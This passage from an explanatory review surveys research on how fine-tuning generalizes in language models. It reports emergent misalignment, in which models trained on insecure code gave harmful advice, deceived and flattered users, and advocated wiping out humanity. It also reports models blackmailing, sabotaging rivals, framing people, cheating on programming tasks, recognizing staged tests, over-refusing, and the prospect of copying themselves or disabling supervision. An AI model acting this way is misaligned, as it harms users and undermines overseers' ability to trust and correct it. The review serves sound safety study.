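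Averaging can also reduce the gains from the new training. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), averaging fully preserved the common sense of a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, but the averaged model scored about ten points lower in mathematics than the ordinary fine-tuned one. Model merging, which combines the weights of several models, has had mixed results. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models forget less when they stay closer to the original weights, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting.

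### How much do language models forget?

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may learn some facts while it loses others. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but 15 answers have changed from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. If each question has four options, a model that scores 70 percent probably knows 60 answers and guesses another 10 correctly. If it guesses those ten again with an overall error rate of 30 percent, about three will turn wrong by chance. Harmon and colleagues use this kind of correction, which here subtracts those three from the 15 and leaves about 12 forgotten questions.

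Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, measured forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Earlier experiments, which trained models on one task after another, had suggested it would be much greater. Larger models tended to forget less. Teaching models to follow instructions caused the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

Some of these losses may occur even though the model retains the relevant knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked a model specialized in programming who had been president of the United States, it could reply and then add code, often with the answer inside the code. The model had retained the fact, but it carried its habit of writing code over to a history question.

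### From insecure code to harmful advice

Much worse habits can spread in the same way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Broadly harmful or deceptive behavior after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating.

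Most of these studies used small sets of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and reported a single rate of harmful answers. Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. They left out any test item on the subject of a model's own fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice could not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it.

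For each behavior, they compare the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behavior. A rise in deception from 60 to 77 percent scores 0.425, because 17 points is 42.5 percent of the 40-point rise that was possible. The table gives averages over all 13 datasets. Ability is the average change, in percentage points, on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

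| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The control models scored close to zero, so neither fine-tuning on a narrow subject nor the test questions cause the problem on their own. The harmful answers in the training data contribute to it.

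The models differed greatly, and the differences had no clear link to size. Ministral-3-14B had the highest score but also lost the most ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but it isn't necessarily safer. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training small added sets of weights, which may have missed a large part of Qwen's network. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run could change the order of models with similar scores.

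A single misalignment rate can miss much of what narrow fine-tuning changes. Eight models fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study (an average rate of 0.00), but their score for discrimination on the larger benchmark rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

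### Which questions bring out the harm?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that researchers can predict, before any fine-tuning, where the harm will appear. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for the harmful training data and for 822 test prompts. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average of the training activations. Finally, they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.

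After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. The link is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the ratings of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the result from the best-performing layer of each network.

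The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code while keeping its content. In one example, false advice about exercise and blood donation became a programming task. They also turned insecure code into advice about programming. Across the models and datasets, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. This fits the distance explanation, because most of the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

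But distance doesn't explain everything. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Adding a few random tokens to a question could also change the harm rating by more than 50 points, and these rating changes had almost no correlation with distance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found independent support for a weaker claim, that similarity inside the model helps to explain which questions are affected. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in how harmful the answers to different questions were, so at least half of the variation has some other cause. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions.

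### Has the model taken on an evil character?

Another explanation is that a model learns many personas from human writing during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens one of them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features inside models that they associated with misaligned personas and could use to increase or reduce emergent misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with ordinary models that they had instructed to be evil. They also gave ordinary models eight examples of evil answers to copy. If emergent misalignment were just a switch to an evil persona, they reasoned, all three should behave alike. These are the correlations between harm and distance from the insecure-code data:

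| Source of the harm | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But instructing Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a persona that appears mainly when prompts resemble the training data. The results are stronger evidence against a complete change of character than against personas playing any role.

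They are also evidence against a single internal switch for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets develop almost the same misalignment direction, a pattern of activations that researchers can remove to make a model less harmful. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for datasets of advice or conversation, but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 percent.

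### Does the model infer bad intentions?

Betley and colleagues suggested that the intention behind the training examples matters. An assistant that slips security holes into code without telling the user is acting maliciously, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. To test this, they changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version did not make the models broadly misaligned, even though the code was still insecure. This is good evidence that what the examples imply can matter.

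But intent can't be the whole explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues halved the effect by changing the format of harmful advice without clearly changing its intent. Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on unpopular tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. In one example from that data, which shows no malice, the assistant says it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos".

### Is a broad lesson easier to learn?

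A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or bad advice in general. Both behaviors fit the training data equally well, because the data contain only questions about money. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general behavior is easier to learn and more stable.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one Qwen model on the financial data with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They found no convincing example of a run that fit the data as well as the others but did less damage elsewhere. In most of their tests, the better a model fit its harmful training data, the more harmful it became on other subjects. This is weak support for Soligo and colleagues' claim, because the study covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training.

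If a model learns the broad solution only because the data fit both solutions, adding good answers on other subjects should help. But it could also teach the model to tell the two situations apart, much as the program in the sheep-and-goats example could use the fences to decide which cue to follow. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some common remedies hide the problem this way. The models pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contains certain triggers.

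Forgetting may also explain part of emergent misalignment. Chat models learn to avoid harmful answers late in training, and further fine-tuning could undo some of that learning. The misaligned models of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tended to give worse answers to questions that the raw pretrained model also answered worse. But the correlation was only about 0.3 on their two larger sets of questions, which means it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation.

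These explanations are compatible, but none is sufficient. Similarity is the best-supported predictor of which questions are affected, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers about money instead of merely wrong ones about medicine. Personas and a preference for broad solutions could explain that, but researchers have tested them on different models and datasets. Using Domingues and colleagues' common set of models, data and controls would allow a fairer comparison.

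### When harmless data teach the wrong lesson

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks without making it harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) call this weird generalization. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. Every training answer was harmless, so a filter that removed harmful examples would have kept them all.

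*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows why fine-tuning on many subjects at once may not be enough to prevent such surprises. Developers usually assemble the data for the stages after pretraining from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behavior. A chunk often has its own style of question, so the model can learn an accidental link between the style and the behavior.

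Suppose one chunk of training data teaches a model to correct false beliefs, and all its questions begin "Is it true that". Another chunk of the same size teaches it to explain true facts, and all its questions begin "Tell me about". Together they have equal numbers of true and false claims, but the opening words reveal which is which. If the model is right only 95 percent of the time when it judges a claim on its merits, it will do better on this data by following the opening words. It may then reject a true claim because the question began "Is it true that". By the earlier formula for shortcuts, judging the claim becomes the better rule once more than 5 percent of the questions break the pattern.

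Murray and colleagues found that models sometimes rejected true facts when a question had a particular format. Their tool SURF searches for such unintended behavior using only a model's answers, and a second tool, TURF, traces it to the training data. They applied the tools to models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Tülu 3, and concluded that the failures often come from chunks of training data that are unbalanced or leave the intended behavior unclear.

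An effective number of domains would not reveal this problem. Four equally large chunks have an effective number of 4 whether each has its own format or all of them share the same four formats. In the first case, the data cover only four of the 16 possible combinations of behavior and format. A developer can cover all 16 without adding examples by dividing each chunk equally among the four formats. Bai, Song and colleagues balanced their harnesses in a similar way, and the resulting model did better on combinations it had not seen. But a developer has to know which features to balance, and Murray and colleagues note that the people who assemble the data often can't see these accidental patterns.

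## Does broader training in conduct carry over to new situations?

If training on insecure code can make a model deceptive about other things, training on good conduct in some situations may improve its conduct in others. Developers need training to carry over in this way because they can't write an example for every decision a model will face. They can train a model on the situations that worry them most, or on quite different ones that call for the same judgment.

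Anthropic has tried both. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. Its main measure is how often a model misbehaves in three such tests, which give it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

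### Practice on the test, or advice to somebody else

To reduce bad choices in the tests, the researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. In one, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats is being compared with a rival AI system, and staff suggest in emails that it sabotage the rival. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted such temptations. The rate of bad choices in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

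Next, they generated responses with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training the model on the responses. In these responses, the assistant still resisted the temptation but explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on the best version of this data cut bad choices to about 3 percent.

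Another dataset differed more from the tests: in it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses do more without human approval, because attackers now move faster than the staff. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only small measures that are easy to reverse.

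| Training data | Size | Bad choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with fuller reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and it led to better results on an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in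 other ways.

### What made the advice work?

The way Anthropic produced the advice suggests that something other than the variety of situations explains why it worked better than practice on the test. Claude first divided the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, into principles and invented scenarios for each. It drafted the users' questions, revised them to sound more natural, and answered them under instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it.

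When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the revision of the questions, the rate of bad choices was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no advice data. The dilemmas were equally varied in both cases, so variety helped very little without good answers.

The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this test shows that the quality of the answers matters, but not that the reasons do. The test-like data is better evidence that the reasons matter, because the assistant resisted the temptation in both versions and the version with fuller reasons worked much better. Ren and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where varied problems helped a lot only if the solutions showed the search for an answer.

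The 28-fold difference between advice and test-like data also has at least two possible causes, because the datasets differed both in who faced the dilemma and in how Claude had polished the answers. Rewriting the test-like responses in the same way as the advice would show how much of the difference came from the change of situation.

### Falling back on stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training meant to make Claude more capable might have caused it as a side effect. The third explanation, which they favor, is that the safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, while the tests made the model an agent that could send emails. With little training for that role, Claude may have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story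 and acted as AIs in fiction tend to act.

Two results support the idea that broader training in conduct carries over to new situations. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, possibly because it was no longer acting as the character that safety training had shaped. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows the constitution. None of the stories were written to resemble the tests, but the model made significantly fewer bad choices. A much larger collection also included invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on a version that emphasized the stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

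The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which all the models kept improving. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the other two explanations. But the reinforcement learning used only environments meant to make the model harmless. The result therefore counts against the idea that safety training caused the blackmail, but provides little evidence about training in coding or other skills.

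If a gap was the cause, more varied safety training should help, even without any scenarios like the tests. To check this, the researchers took chats in which users make harmful requests and added tool definitions, which describe software the model could call. They also made the opening instructions longer and more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Models trained on a mixture of plain and altered chats improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The effect was small but statistically significant.

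This is the study's most direct evidence for breadth, because the requests were identical and only their setting changed. The test resembles the experiment in which Bai, Song and colleagues varied an agent's harness. The researchers changed the opening instructions along with the tools, so the tools may explain only part of the result.

### Rewarding honesty and caution

OpenAI tried to produce similar transfer through reinforcement learning alone. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training on realistic conversations that target 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. The conversations cover 12 domains, such as health, law, education and engineering, and each conversation has its own list of what a good answer should do. In one engineering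 example, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and the model earns points for avoiding a risky software update to the whole fleet.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The first received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5 percent of that data with the new conversations. They then compared the models on 53 tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice that others had built for different purposes. The second model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

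Some of the improvement looks like better judgment. In one test, a user planned to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, while home alone and asked only for calming films. As with the question about statins and breakfast, the user didn't mention the most important fact, which is that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The standard model recommended five films. The other model warned of the risk, suggested asking a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually, and then recommended films.

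To check whether the model had merely practiced the subjects in the tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with health conversations as its only trait data. This model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although health conversations are unrelated to code. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without the health and science conversations still improved on tests of medical and mental health advice.

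Training on one domain was therefore enough for substantial transfer. The averages of 9.1 and 11.3 points come from different sets of tests, so they aren't evidence of whether training on 12 domains works better than training on one. The health conversations covered only one subject, but they presumably rewarded many of the same traits.

The most informative control kept all the varied conversations and changed only the reward. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original reward. As in Anthropic's experiment with unrewritten advice, a wide range of situations was not enough without training that favored the right way of handling them.

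### Is the model just more cautious?

A model could score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. OpenAI's trait model did refuse more often than the standard model, in 23.9 percent of answers on the alignment tests compared with 13.2 percent. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which is still rare, but users would notice some of them.

Refusals don't explain most of the gain, though. Among questions that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also matched or beat the standard model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematics scores fell when they taught models to say "I don't know."

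Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the good behavior held up when they put an instruction to give bad medical guidance before health questions. The standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to give careful guidance improved both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait model had not simply stopped following instructions.

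In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment. The trait model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

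### Do good traits support one another?

Such wide transfer would make sense if honesty, caution and fairness all came from one underlying disposition. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of this across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's honesty on one test is a weak predictor of its conduct on most others.

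*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026), an academic study of open models, gives more reason for doubt. The researchers trained four Olmo and Qwen models on 49 of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and tested them in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' activations when they acted on each value predicted these side effects better, with a correlation of 0.45.

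Training can also have unwelcome side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic flattered users more and made many more errors.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B separately on 64 random sets of six values. They inserted a reply that violated one of these values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model went back to following its training. Models were more likely to recover when their six values had similar internal representations (rank correlation 0.43). Training a model on dissimilar values may therefore make it easier to divert from them. OpenAI's traits may have transferred well partly because they were more closely related than a random set would be, but this is a guess, since the two teams used different models and tests.

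Training on more varied examples also gave mixed results for classifiers that flag misconduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained on six extra kinds of failure at once with groups of classifiers each trained on one extra kind. Training on all six at once clearly helped to detect a seventh kind when that kind was scheming or hidden use of tools, but made little difference for most others.

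### How far can the tests be trusted?

The two studies with the largest gains come from companies that trained the models, chose the tests and built many of those tests themselves. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently with another company's models, and they ask other laboratories to replicate their work. OpenAI's results support the idea that conduct can transfer between situations, but they don't replicate Anthropic's finding about reasons, because OpenAI rewarded good answers and did not compare answers with and without explanations.

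Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. Anthropic ran most of its experiments on models whose pretraining ended before it published the blackmail scenarios, so those models couldn't have memorized them. They could still have recognized a scenario as staged because it combined an imminent shutdown with a conveniently timed discovery of an affair.

OpenAI has better evidence on this point, because 16 of its 53 tests draw on real use of its products. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 tests works out to about 11.5 points. The gap may exist because the model behaves best when a question looks like a test, or because ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement. Either way, 3.6 points is the safer estimate of what users would see.

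### Should developers train on the most dangerous decisions?

Kutasov and colleagues think direct practice is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They consider it risky for blackmail, which they see as one symptom of a broader problem. Practice on blackmail scenarios can stop the blackmail without fixing the broader problem. After such practice, a good score on the blackmail test also no longer shows how the model would behave in a situation it hasn't practiced.

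The opposing argument is that some decisions are too important to leave to transfer from other training. A model that can copy itself to another computer or disable its supervision faces a choice unlike advising someone on a copyright dispute. If its training never includes such choices, its developer has to hope that lessons from minor cases will apply to major ones. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail gives this argument some support, because the company had relied on chat training to carry over to agents, which it failed to do.

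Direct practice could still teach a shortcut. If every temptation in training looks contrived, a model can learn to behave well only in contrived scenes, much as a program meant to recognize goats can learn to look for rocks instead. Anthropic tried to make even its advice data less artificial. It told Claude to leave out users who introduce themselves by name, long and tidy explanations that few people would type, and claims about the model's abilities that the model could recognize as false.

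The two positions are partly compatible. A developer could train on several kinds of high-stakes decision, in many realistic settings and with good reasons in the answers, while keeping other kinds only for testing. Results from the test-like data with fuller reasons suggest that direct practice can work much better than it did in Anthropic's first attempt. But the kinds kept for testing would have to differ from those used in training in more than their details, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how different two moral decisions are to a model.
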